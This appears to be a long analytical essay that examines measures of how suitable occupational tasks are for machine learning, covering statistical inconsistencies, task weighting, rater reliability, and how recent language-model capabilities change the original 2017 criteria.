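The task scores are only weak evidence for the argument. The researchers counted how many of each occupation's tasks scored above the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of all task scores. Most occupations had at least some tasks above the 90th percentile, and none had all of its tasks there. But random scores would give much the same result. An occupation with 20 tasks would have an 88 percent chance of at least one in the top tenth, and practically no chance of having all 20 there. Percentiles also only rank tasks against each other. Nobody has shown what score a task needs before a machine can do it, so the distribution cannot establish how many jobs are fully automatable. The prediction that jobs will be redesigned may well be right, but it rests more on the economics and on everyday knowledge of how varied jobs are than on these counts.

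The redesign argument is also in some tension with the occupation scores, because it takes account of bottlenecks between tasks, which averaging ignores. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of how AI exposure differs between countries, relays the criticism that averaging task scores implies a linear production structure, in which each task adds to output separately. Two occupations with the same average may fare quite differently if the exposed tasks form a chain in one of them, or if one unexposed task holds up all the others.

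Fixed scores also cannot show whether the predicted redesign has happened. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) makes this objection to occupation-level measures in general and uses job postings instead, so that exposure can change as employers rewrite their requirements. For a manager planning a redesign, the mix of exposure within particular jobs is more useful than a national average. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight language models rated the tasks in UK civil service job descriptions, and exposure varied substantially within and between roles. The study proposes using exposure in job design to identify the most exposed tasks and where there is room for redesign rather than displacement.

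### A spread that is too large

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.596 for task scores within occupations, or 17.2 percent of the mean. This is nearly twice the 0.31 they report for all tasks in all occupations, so the two figures can hardly describe the same scores.

The law of total variance shows why. It divides the variance of all task scores into two parts:

variance of all tasks = average variance within occupations + variance of the occupations' means

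The total variance is the sum of the average variance within occupations and the variance between them. Neither part can be negative, so the average variance within occupations cannot exceed the total. The published standard deviations give a total variance of 0.31² = 0.096 and a variance between occupations of 0.11² = 0.012. That leaves 0.084 within occupations, or a standard deviation of 0.29. The reported standard deviation within occupations is 0.596, which gives a variance of 0.355, almost four times the total.

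The law holds exactly only if each occupation counts in proportion to its number of tasks and its mean is unweighted, but the published occupation scores use importance weights. Averaging the spread over occupations instead of tasks would also change the result a little. So would the common practice of dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which adds less than 3 percent for an occupation with 20 tasks. None of these differences would come near to doubling the figure. A misprint is also unlikely, since 0.596 is 17.2 percent of the stated mean of 3.466. Perhaps the researchers calculated 0.596 from a different version of the scores, or before they had averaged the ratings.

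The replication by Steele and Cruz confirms the 0.11 for occupations, but neither it nor the article resolves the discrepancy. The abstract of Rock's doctoral thesis, *Essays on information technology, intangible capital, and the economics of artificial intelligence* (2019), which includes the companion paper, concludes that few occupations can be fully automated and many may be redesigned, but it gives no spread. The catalogue entry mentions a replication package on openICPSR, a data archive. Anyone with the task scores could resolve the discrepancy by computing the spread for each occupation.

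Until somebody does, 0.29 is the safer figure for the spread of task scores within occupations. It is still more than two and a half times the spread between occupations, and it puts about 87 percent of the variance in task scores within occupations. So the claim that most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks does not depend on the 0.596, which is probably too high by a factor of two.

### Weighting tasks by importance or by time

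*occ2vec* (2021), a study of how to represent occupations numerically, describes the three O*NET scales for weighting tasks: how important a task is to the occupation, how relevant it is, and how often people perform it. The SML scores use importance, though this makes little difference.

Weighting tasks by importance changes occupation scores little, partly because the importance ratings are fairly similar across tasks. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) lists the ratings for a computer programmer's 17 tasks, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They range from 0.46 to 0.86. After division by their total, the most important task has a weight of 7.7 percent and the least important 4.1 percent, compared with 5.9 percent under equal weighting. Steele and Cruz found a correlation of 0.986 between weighted and unweighted occupation scores for suitability for machine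 learning (SML). *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* found a correlation of 0.9995 for a different exposure index.

Importance ratings are also incomplete. Steele and Cruz had them for only 659 of 923 occupations, so they weighted tasks equally to score the rest. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used a recent O*NET release with a much smaller gap. In that release, 17,951 of 18,797 tasks had a valid rating and only 26 occupations had none.

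Steele and Cruz concluded that weighting has virtually no effect on the distribution of scores. This is true, but weighting has more effect on an individual occupation's rank. The two versions of the scores have a correlation of 0.986 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so an occupation's two scores typically differ by about 0.018. In the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together, that difference corresponds to nearly 90 places.

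A steeper formula can give important tasks more influence. *Working with AI* (2025), which measures how people use a Microsoft chatbot at work, sets each task's weight at

2^importance × relevance

where relevance is the fraction of surveyed workers who said that the task was part of their job. A task with an importance of 5 then counts four times as much as an equally relevant task with an importance of 3, instead of 1.67 times as much. In the radiologist example, with equal relevance, this raises the score from 3.49 to 3.54.

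Weighting by time is a bigger departure. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, object that a simple average treats a task that someone does continuously like one that comes up occasionally. They use O*NET's answers on relevance and frequency to estimate each task's share of working time, π(t), and calculate

exposure of an occupation = Σ π(t) × exposure of task t

where the shares add up to 1. The shares are approximate. Frequency is not duration, and a task that takes a minute every hour uses less of the week than one that takes a whole day every Friday.

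Suppose that the radiologist spends 70 percent of the time interpreting images, 20 percent on biopsies and similar procedures, and 10 percent advising on equipment. The score becomes

0.70 × 3.9 + 0.20 × 3.1 + 0.10 × 3.4 = 3.69

A second radiologist, who specializes in procedures, might spend 20 percent of the time on images and 70 percent on procedures, and would score 3.29. By the Canadian cut-offs, the first radiologist's work is highly exposed and the second's has low exposure, but both score an unremarkable 3.49 when tasks are weighted by importance. With 27 tasks instead of three, the gap between their scores would usually be smaller, but it can still be large if one task takes up most of the day.

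Across all occupations, time weights may matter less than this example implies. Massenkoff and McCrory built an exposure measure from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and had Claude estimate the time workers spend on each task. According to Steele and Cruz, Massenkoff and McCrory reported that their results were insensitive to the weighting. Their measure differs from SML and scores many tasks at zero, so this is only indirect evidence about SML.

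The better choice of weights depends on what the score is for. Weighting tasks by time is the natural choice for estimating how many hours of work a technology could affect. But it would nearly ignore a rare task such as treating a dangerous reaction to sedation, which may be the reason the hospital needs a doctor in the room. Weighting by importance gives such a task some weight, though it cannot show that the job is impossible without it.

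The choice matters more when researchers convert scores into money. Brynjolfsson's slides multiply each task's O*NET weight by the occupation's wage and treat the result as the pay attributable to that task. The activities that are in the top tenth for SML and score above 4 for measurability add up to a total wage value of $713 billion. Weights that vary as little as the importance ratings give minor tasks too large a share of this money. In the radiologist example, 23 percent of the salary would go to advice on equipment, which takes 10 percent of the time.

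## How far the ratings depend on who gives them

### Who judged what

Experts in machine learning helped with SML mainly at the start. The researchers interviewed a group of them to develop the criteria, and experts later validated the rubric. A team at MIT then tried the rubric on a representative set of tasks. After that, workers on CrowdFlower rated the full list of activities, and the 2018 scores come from their answers.

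Descriptions of the project can make it unclear who gave the ratings. An article from MIT says that the researchers "applied the questions to each job" and then used a crowdsourcing platform for the scoring, so a reader could easily think the researchers answered the questions themselves. The 2018 paper also thanks prominent people in AI and robotics, including Rodney Brooks, Daniela Rus and Sebastian Thrun, for comments on drafts, not for ratings.

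SML is therefore accurately described as expert-designed and crowd-rated, not expert-rated. Experts endorsed general propositions, such as that machine learning suits tasks with immediate feedback, and crowd workers decided whether a particular activity has immediate feedback. Brokerage clerks come out near the top of the ranking, but the method didn't require any expert to consider what they do.

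Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say in the paper how many experts checked the rubric or how they checked it. They also do not compare the MIT team's ratings with the crowd's. That comparison would show whether people who understood the rubric well gave much the same answers as people who saw it for the first time on a crowdsourcing site.

### Where ratings go wrong

A crowd worker may know neither the job nor the technology. Few people have seen a mortician at work, for example, yet morticians have the third-highest SML score of any occupation. That score might reflect the paperwork involved in a funeral, or raters who had little idea what the job requires. Septiandri and colleagues object to SML partly because differences in expertise and culture between crowd workers may make the ratings inconsistent.

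Workers also have a reason to answer questions they don't understand. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon surveyed 100 workers on CrowdFlower, the platform that supplied the SML ratings. Workers there try to balance earning money against keeping a good reputation, and they attempt poorly formulated tasks even when they don't fully understand them. They may lose the payment if they skip a confusing question, but they usually keep it if they guess.

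Abstract wording makes guessing more likely, as with customer complaints. "Care for animals" could mean filling a trough or nursing a sick horse. Unsure raters may also choose the middle of the scale. Suppose 30 percent of the answers about each activity are 3s from unsure raters. In a plain average, an activity that informed raters would score 4.2 gets 3.84, and one they would score 2.4 gets 2.58. The activities stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks by 30 percent. Using medians, as SML does, limits this distortion as long as most raters know what to answer.

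People tend to judge a technology by the products they have used. Someone who has struggled with an automated telephone menu may doubt that software could ever handle a conversation, while someone with a robot vacuum cleaner may think that machines can already do nearly all cleaning. Because millions of people know the same products, these errors are likely to be in the same direction.

Experts know more about the technology, but they may be too enthusiastic about their own field or have a stake in how others see it. They can also disagree with each other. Benzell and Fradkin, in *What can we learn from AI exposure*, interviewed Daniel Rock, who recalled a 2013 seminar at MIT. The speaker, who was building self-driving cars, said the technology was decades away, while other knowledgeable people were saying five to ten years. Rock took up the subject partly because such able people could disagree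 so widely.

### Random error and shared bias

Some of these errors cancel out when a researcher averages several raters, and others do not. Call a rater's error the difference between the rating given and the rating that a fully informed person would give. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of σ and that any two raters' errors on the same item have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the mean of n ratings is then

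σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Increasing the number of raters, n, shrinks the second term but does not affect the first. If the raters' errors are independent, ρ is zero and enough raters will reduce the overall error almost to nothing. But if the raters share a misconception, ρ is positive and the overall error never falls below σ√ρ, however many people take part.

The table gives the standard deviation of the error in the mean rating when a single rating is typically off by one point. The correlation of 0.2 is invented, because nobody has published the true figure for SML.

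| Number of raters | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.45 |

When raters' errors are partly shared, going from seven raters to a hundred costs fourteen times as much but reduces the error by less than a fifth.

An SML score has some protection because it averages 23 statements as well as several raters. Seven raters and 23 statements make 161 answers. If every answer had an independent error of one point, the error in an activity's score would be only 1/√161, or 0.08, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.32 between activities. (This treats the medians as means, which is close enough here.)

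However, the same worker answers all 23 statements about an activity, so a worker who misunderstands the activity will get many of the answers wrong together. If one worker's errors on different statements have a correlation of 0.2, the error in a seven-person score rises to 0.18. Errors would then account for about a third of the variance between activities, even though the seven workers erred independently of one another.

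Averaging across an occupation's tasks reduces the error further. With 20 tasks, an error of 0.18 per task falls to about 0.04, if the errors on different tasks are independent. That is tolerable for separating clerks from plasterers, but in the crowded middle of the ranking a difference of 0.04 corresponds to almost 200 places.

Bias that raters share across a whole type of work is more serious, because averaging over raters or tasks does not remove it. If raters overrated only office work, even by a tenth of a point, they would raise the scores of clerical occupations by nearly one standard deviation of the occupation scores. Overrating all activities by half a point would not change the ranking.

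### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same score, beyond what chance would produce. For two raters and a fixed set of categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two people each call 80 of 100 tasks suitable and give the same verdict on 80 of them. Their agreement is only 12 percentage points above chance, because two people who said "suitable" at random 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of the tasks (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38. For comparison, Septiandri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.84, but this was for two members of their own team answering a fairly narrow question, whether 100 patents were relevant to the tasks that a program had matched them with.

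For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

An ICC of 1 means that raters always agree about each item, and 0 means that knowing the item doesn't help predict the rating. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can be used when several raters each rate different items. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

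The 2018 paper gives none of these statistics for SML. It refers readers to its supplementary materials and a companion paper for how the ratings were processed. Either may include a figure, but later descriptions of the measure do not give one. This gap could be filled by calculating the ICC from the raw ratings.

A high ICC would still not prove the ratings right, because raters who share a misconception agree with one another, which raises the ICC. Low agreement is a clear warning that individual ratings depend on who gives them, and high agreement would rule out only that problem.

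### The 2019 scores as a repeat test

Another way to check a measure is to repeat it with different people. The researchers later collected new ratings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing platform, with further refinements and better quality control. The scores they published in 2019 appear to come from this second round.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | CrowdFlower | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
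| Activities | 2,069 | 2,059 |
| Occupations | 964 | 950 |
| Lowest task score | 2.38 | 2.13 |
| Highest task score | 4.48 | 4.00 |
| Ratings on data types | Unclear whether all four count | Only the highest counts |
| Correlation with wage percentile | −0.14 | About −0.5, inferred below |

The number of raters per activity may also have risen, from about seven to the ten in Brynjolfsson's slides.

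The new rule on data types could account for the lower minimum, but probably not for the lower maximum. A score of 4.48 over 23 statements means a total of 103 points. Keeping only the highest of the four data ratings removes three ratings and at most 15 points, which leaves at least 88 points over 20 ratings, or an average of 4.40. So unless the top activity is no longer on the list, the fall to 4.00 must come from different answers or a different way of combining them. If more raters and better checks removed some random error, the range should narrow, because the most extreme scores in any noisy set are partly due to luck.

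The link between the scores and pay changed more. The 2018 correlation was weak, but in 2019 the researchers concluded that machine learning would disproportionately affect people in lower-wage jobs. In their regression, an occupation's score falls by 0.0034 for each percentile it rises in the wage distribution (t-statistic 18.5), so an occupation at the 90th percentile would score 0.27 lower than one at the 10th.

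They did not give a correlation, but for a simple regression with one observation per occupation it follows from the t-statistic:

r = −18.5 / √(18.5² + 950 − 2) = −0.52

Running the regression on about 18,000 tasks instead would give a correlation of −0.14, exactly as in 2018. But a slope of 0.0034 would then require a standard deviation of about 0.72 in the task scores, which is hardly possible when they all lie between 2.13 and 4.00. The regression on occupations fits much better, and implies that pay accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores instead of 2 percent.

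A drop in random error cannot explain a change this large. Random error weakens correlations, but it would have to make up more than nine tenths of the variance in the 2018 occupation scores to turn −0.52 into −0.14. A change in the scoring is a more likely cause. If the 2018 averages included all four data types, much well-paid office work would have received a bonus for varied data in 2018 and lost it in 2019. Different raters may also have made different assumptions about low-paid jobs.

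The two rounds are only a partial repeat test, because the platform, the quality control and probably the formula all changed between them. A proper test would change only the raters and report how closely the two sets of scores for the same activities agree. The researchers have not reported that figure in the 2018 paper or with the 2019 scores. Still, the comparison casts doubt on any claim about SML and inequality that uses only one round.

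### What AI experts said about tasks

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, surveyed 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields. Experts in Osborne's earlier study with Carl Frey had labelled whole occupations, but here each expert rated the five most important tasks in each of five occupations. For each task, they answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today), with an "unsure" option.

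The survey produced 4,599 ratings for tasks in 70 occupations, or about 13 per task. Almost all the respondents had academic experience in a relevant field. Their confidence in their answers averaged 67.9, with a standard deviation of 20.7, which means many of them had considerable doubts.

Duckworth and colleagues combined the ratings with a statistical method rather than a simple average. The method estimates how reliable each expert is from how well their answers agree with other people's, and gives the more reliable experts more weight. This is a sensible way to handle careless or eccentric raters, but it does not correct bias that the experts share. It may even make that bias worse, because an expert who is right when most of the others are wrong looks unreliable. The method also pushed the combined labels towards the ends of the scale. The paper does not report a kappa or a similar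 figure, so it is hard to tell how much the experts disagreed before their ratings were combined.

The researchers then averaged the task labels into labels for O*NET's activities and trained a model to predict the rest from the skills, knowledge and abilities that each activity requires. Its predictions came within half a point of the experts' labels 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for predicting the average for every activity. The experts' opinions evidently followed some pattern, but these descriptions of the work could not capture it well.

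Some of the labels look odd. The experts' combined label for "Care for animals" was 4.0, completely automatable, while "Collect dirty dishes or other tableware" got 1.0. The 70 occupations included farmworkers who look after animals, so the experts may well have been thinking of automatic feeding or milking. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that an activity's title may miss something critical about the tasks behind it. They also suspect that some expert beliefs were unreasonable. Their example is positioning moulds for construction, which experts labelled completely automatable although conditions on a building site make it hard.

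Self-interest may also have affected the results. Programming and technology design were among the characteristics that most reduced an activity's predicted automatability. Duckworth and colleagues remark that their respondents are "relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be". Education had the lowest score of the 22 occupational groups, at 1.72, and teaching courses at college level was among the least automatable activities. Many of the respondents were academics, so they were partly judging their own work. They may have underrated what a machine could do in that work, or understood it better than they understood sewing, which the model scored at 4.0.

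Physical work did better with these experts than under the SML rubric. Physical and manual activities averaged 2.96, the highest of nine broad groups, and production jobs averaged 3.40, the highest of the occupational groups. The experts considered any existing technology, including robots and ordinary factory machinery, whereas SML covers only machine learning. Disagreement between the experts and the crowd therefore does not explain the whole difference.

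### Experts and workers side by side

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, asked both AI experts and people who do the work. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, drawn from 104 occupations. Between January and May 2025, they recruited 1,500 workers, mostly through online platforms. Unlike the SML raters, these workers rated only tasks from their own occupation and had to confirm that they had done each one. They also described their work aloud before rating it. The experts were 52 researchers and practitioners with experience of AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of work on their own.

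Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, and experts used a matching scale to rate how far current AI could do it. The two ratings were only weakly correlated (0.17), but this is not a disagreement about facts, because wanting AI to do a task is different from believing that it can. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks that they enjoyed or that they feared losing their job over.

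The two groups also rated each task on a five-level scale of human involvement. At the first level, AI handles the task alone. At the third, the person and AI are equal partners, and at the fifth, AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. The two groups' ratings are more comparable here. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level they desire, but the question asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, so the answers probably mix what workers want with what they think AI can do.

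Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 percent of the tasks. If both groups had chosen evenly at random among the five levels, they would have matched on about 20 percent. Workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary for 47.5 percent of the tasks, and less for about a quarter. Experts put 16 occupations mainly at the first level, including computer programmers and travel agents. Editors were the only occupation that workers put mainly at the fifth level.

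AI experts do not always protect their own kind of work when they rate it. Experts who write software for a living judged that programming needed very little human involvement. Enthusiasm for their own products might explain that rating, but by 2025 they also had good evidence of what AI could do with code.

Agreement among the experts was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.539 for what AI could do and 0.511 for human involvement, both below the usual minimum of 0.67. At least two experts rated each task, and further reviews kept the standard deviation of their ratings to 1 or less. The alphas probably describe the ratings after these reviews, in which case experts working entirely independently would have agreed less.

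For the workers, Shao and colleagues calculated an ICC of 0.05 for the wish to automate. Differences between tasks accounted for only 5 percent of the variance, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. They regard this as a small-to-moderate but real signal. It is a weak basis for conclusions about single tasks. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

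The study had at most about eight ratings per task on average, which gives a reliability of 0.30. At that level, about 70 percent of the variation in the tasks' average ratings would be due to who happened to answer. When the researchers kept only 238 tasks with a stronger signal, the ICC rose to 0.405, but it was bound to rise somewhat because they had chosen those tasks partly for workers' agreement about them. It is more reassuring that the proportions of tasks with high or low desire and capability hardly changed.

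None of this shows which group is right about feasibility. Workers know about awkward cases that task descriptions leave out, but some may understate what a machine could do because they fear for their jobs. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Rock mentions that mathematicians sent angry e-mails to a co-author because *GPTs are GPTs* had rated them as highly exposed. But the experts in WORKBank put mathematicians at the highest level of human involvement. Both ratings could be correct, since software might halve the time a task takes and still need a person throughout.

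### What narrow questions can fix

A defender of SML can reply that the crowd workers were asked about specific features of the work, such as whether feedback is immediate or whether the activity needs long-term planning, and not whether a machine could do the job. People can answer such questions sensibly without knowing how a neural network works. The experts' knowledge shaped the choice of statements. The raters' overall hopes or fears about AI should then have less influence on the score.

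This is a good argument for much of the rubric. In the survey by Duckworth and colleagues, experts labelled "Communicate with customers to resolve complaints or ensure satisfaction" 1.0, not automatable at all. On the rubric, the invented ratings for a very similar activity averaged 3.38 out of 5. By answering narrow questions, a rater notices that sorting complaints is easier for a machine than calming an angry customer. A single verdict hides that difference and probably depends more on which part of the activity the rater thought of first.

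The OECD tried something similar with experts in September 2022. According to its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, they re-rated some occupational tasks in terms of several predefined capabilities that each task required. The organizers expected this to help the experts think about general features of the technology instead of the details of a particular workplace. A later workshop discussed both advantages and limitations of the method, so narrower questions did not remove the difficulty even for people who knew the field.

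Some of SML's statements still require technical judgement, such as whether someone could specify an activity's inputs and outputs in machine-readable form, or recast the activity as ranking options and predicting numbers. Crowd workers are poorly qualified to make these judgements. The other statements require knowledge of the job being rated, such as a mortician's, which crowd workers may also lack. Narrow questions reduce the need for expertise in AI far more than the need for expertise in the job.

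Asking separate questions does not guarantee independent answers either. A worker who has decided that an activity is "the kind of thing computers do" may agree with one statement after another because of that impression. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The filter for identical answers catches only the most extreme cases. Researchers with the raw ratings could look for the rest by checking whether a worker who rates an activity unusually high on one statement also does so on unrelated ones. They could also ask a few dozen workers from the relevant occupations, and a few AI experts, to apply the same rubric to the same hundred activities as the crowd. That would be fairly cheap and would directly test the reply, which is plausible but so far unproven.

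Errors in the rubric would remain even if every rater answered perfectly, because all raters work from the same statements and the same formula combines their answers. In the variance formula, a mistaken criterion is an error with a correlation of 1 between raters, so averaging the ratings of a thousand careful people would not reduce it.

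## Which of the 2017 criteria still hold

A criterion can also be right at first and become wrong later. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote theirs for systems that each learned one function from labelled examples. Developers of language models now start by pretraining a model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of general text. They then train it on problems whose answers a program can check. This produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many developers also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, so that it can work as an agent.

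Because of these changes, some of the eight criteria now barely separate what AI can do from what it can't, while the need for clear feedback may matter more than it did in 2017.

### Inputs, outputs and labelled examples

Supervised learning could produce only the fixed kind of answer its labels contained. A language model takes in text and returns text, so the same model can classify a complaint and write the reply. Nearly all office work now has inputs and outputs a machine can read, so the rubric's statement about them hardly distinguishes one office task from another. Defining the task clearly still helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

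The need for a large labelled data set has changed even more. A network that starts with no knowledge of a subject needs many examples of each task. In pretraining, the next word in a document serves as the label for the words before it, so ordinary text supplies the examples. Much of what the model learns this way carries over to tasks that nobody has prepared data for.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how far it carries over. Workers graded AI output on tasks from their own occupations. The researchers began with 18,786 tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to select those where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. This left 11,768 tasks and removed most physical work. A newer model, GPT-5, then wrote short scenarios for these tasks, each containing all the information needed to complete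 the task. The researchers collected answers from 41 general-purpose models released between June 2023 and August 2025, giving every model the same prompt and a limit of 700 words per answer.

The graders lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader first confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative of the task, then rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 on the nine-point scale meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's answer, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, repetitive ratings and similar problems. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 scenarios and 60,845 ratings.

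Workers judged 60 percent of the answers usable without edits, 49.7 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better than an average worker's. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the rate would reach 88 to 97 percent on most such tasks by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast.

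Nobody trained these models separately for each of the 6,648 tasks, so the second criterion clearly no longer holds for text. The study also shows the advantages of testing models directly over using only a rubric. SML raters had to judge features of the work, which a formula then turned into a score, while these workers saw an actual answer and only had to decide whether it would be acceptable in a job they knew. Direct testing also produces a failure rate, which can't be worked out from a rubric score such as 3.4 out of 5.

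But a grader's approval is still an opinion, and a worker may accept a well-written memo that contains a wrong figure. The mistake may be discovered only when somebody acts on it. The scenarios were also easier than real work because they included everything the model needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work draws on context such as earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A firm that wants a model to handle complaints no longer needs thousands of labelled complaints, but it does have to give the model its refund policy and the customer's history. The rubric's statement that a computer records the task's information, or could, therefore holds better today than the criterion behind it.

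### Long chains of reasoning

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell exempted Go and chess, which a computer can practise by itself, from this criterion. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to let models practise mathematics and programming in a similar way. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer or runs tests on the code, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Pretraining has also supplied much of the background knowledge that systems lacked in 2017.

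Proving theorems probably depends as much as any work on long chains of reasoning and on what other people have already established, and AI can now do some of it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

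These successes still resemble the old exception for board games, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. They show that the length of an argument is no longer an obstacle when a machine can check the result, but they are weaker evidence about arguments that no machine can check. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell gave developing a winning legal strategy as an example of an unsuitable task. A language model can now write such a strategy, but nobody can rerun a trial many times to learn which strategies win. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, legal tasks had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families, at 49.8 percent. That figure is based on only 600 ratings, and people who work in law may be harsher graders.

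The rubric's statements don't distinguish between kinds of complex, abstract reasoning. A rater who decides that a task requires such reasoning lowers its score by the same amount whether the task is proving a theorem or planning a defence.

### The one-second rule

Ng's rule about tasks that take less than a second of thought made sense in 2017, because what people do at a glance is mostly recognition, which neural networks did best. Longer tasks usually required several different steps, and a network trained for one step could not do the others.

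METR also uses human time as its measure of difficulty, but estimates the limit by testing instead of fixing it in advance. It pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model finishes them.

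The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is 97,200 seconds, so as a limit on what AI can do in software, the one-second rule is now too low by a factor of nearly 100,000.

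The 27-hour estimate is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

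Whether length still matters within a model's range depends on the kind of work. One common argument says that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes 100 steps with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. Success should then collapse once tasks pass a certain length. Mertens and colleagues tested this by fitting

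log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(human time)

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They found a β of −0.27. A tenfold increase in length therefore lowers a success rate of 60 percent only to about 53 percent. When they fitted earlier METR data in the same way, β was −1.08, which would take 60 percent down to 34.

They considered several explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think it more likely that the tasks differ in kind. One bug can make a program useless, while a report with one weak paragraph is often still acceptable. If so, the damage done by a single mistake is what matters,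 and task length is partly a proxy for it.

The comparison also shows that a time horizon means little outside the set of tasks used to measure it. Mertens and colleagues' curve for all their models falls to 50 percent at about 100 hours. Taken literally, that would give models from 2023 to 2025 a longer horizon than METR found for the best public models of November 2026.

### Feedback and the cost of errors

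Supervised learning needed feedback to supply the correct labels. Reinforcement learning has made feedback more important, because developers can train a model on long tasks only if they can tell when it has succeeded. Models have improved most in mathematics and coding, where success is easier to check.

METR's latest tests included some work that takes judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving, and METR rated the designs of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar"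 for models a year earlier.

OpenAI's records of its own research also show rapid but uneven progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. But success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Tests can check code, so the availability of feedback evidently does not fully explain which tasks agents do well.

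The criterion "A tolerance for error and no need for provably correct or optimal solutions" holds only in part. Learning systems still produce their answers statistically and make mistakes, but the Lean proofs are provably correct, so the second half of the criterion no longer holds wherever a formal checker exists.

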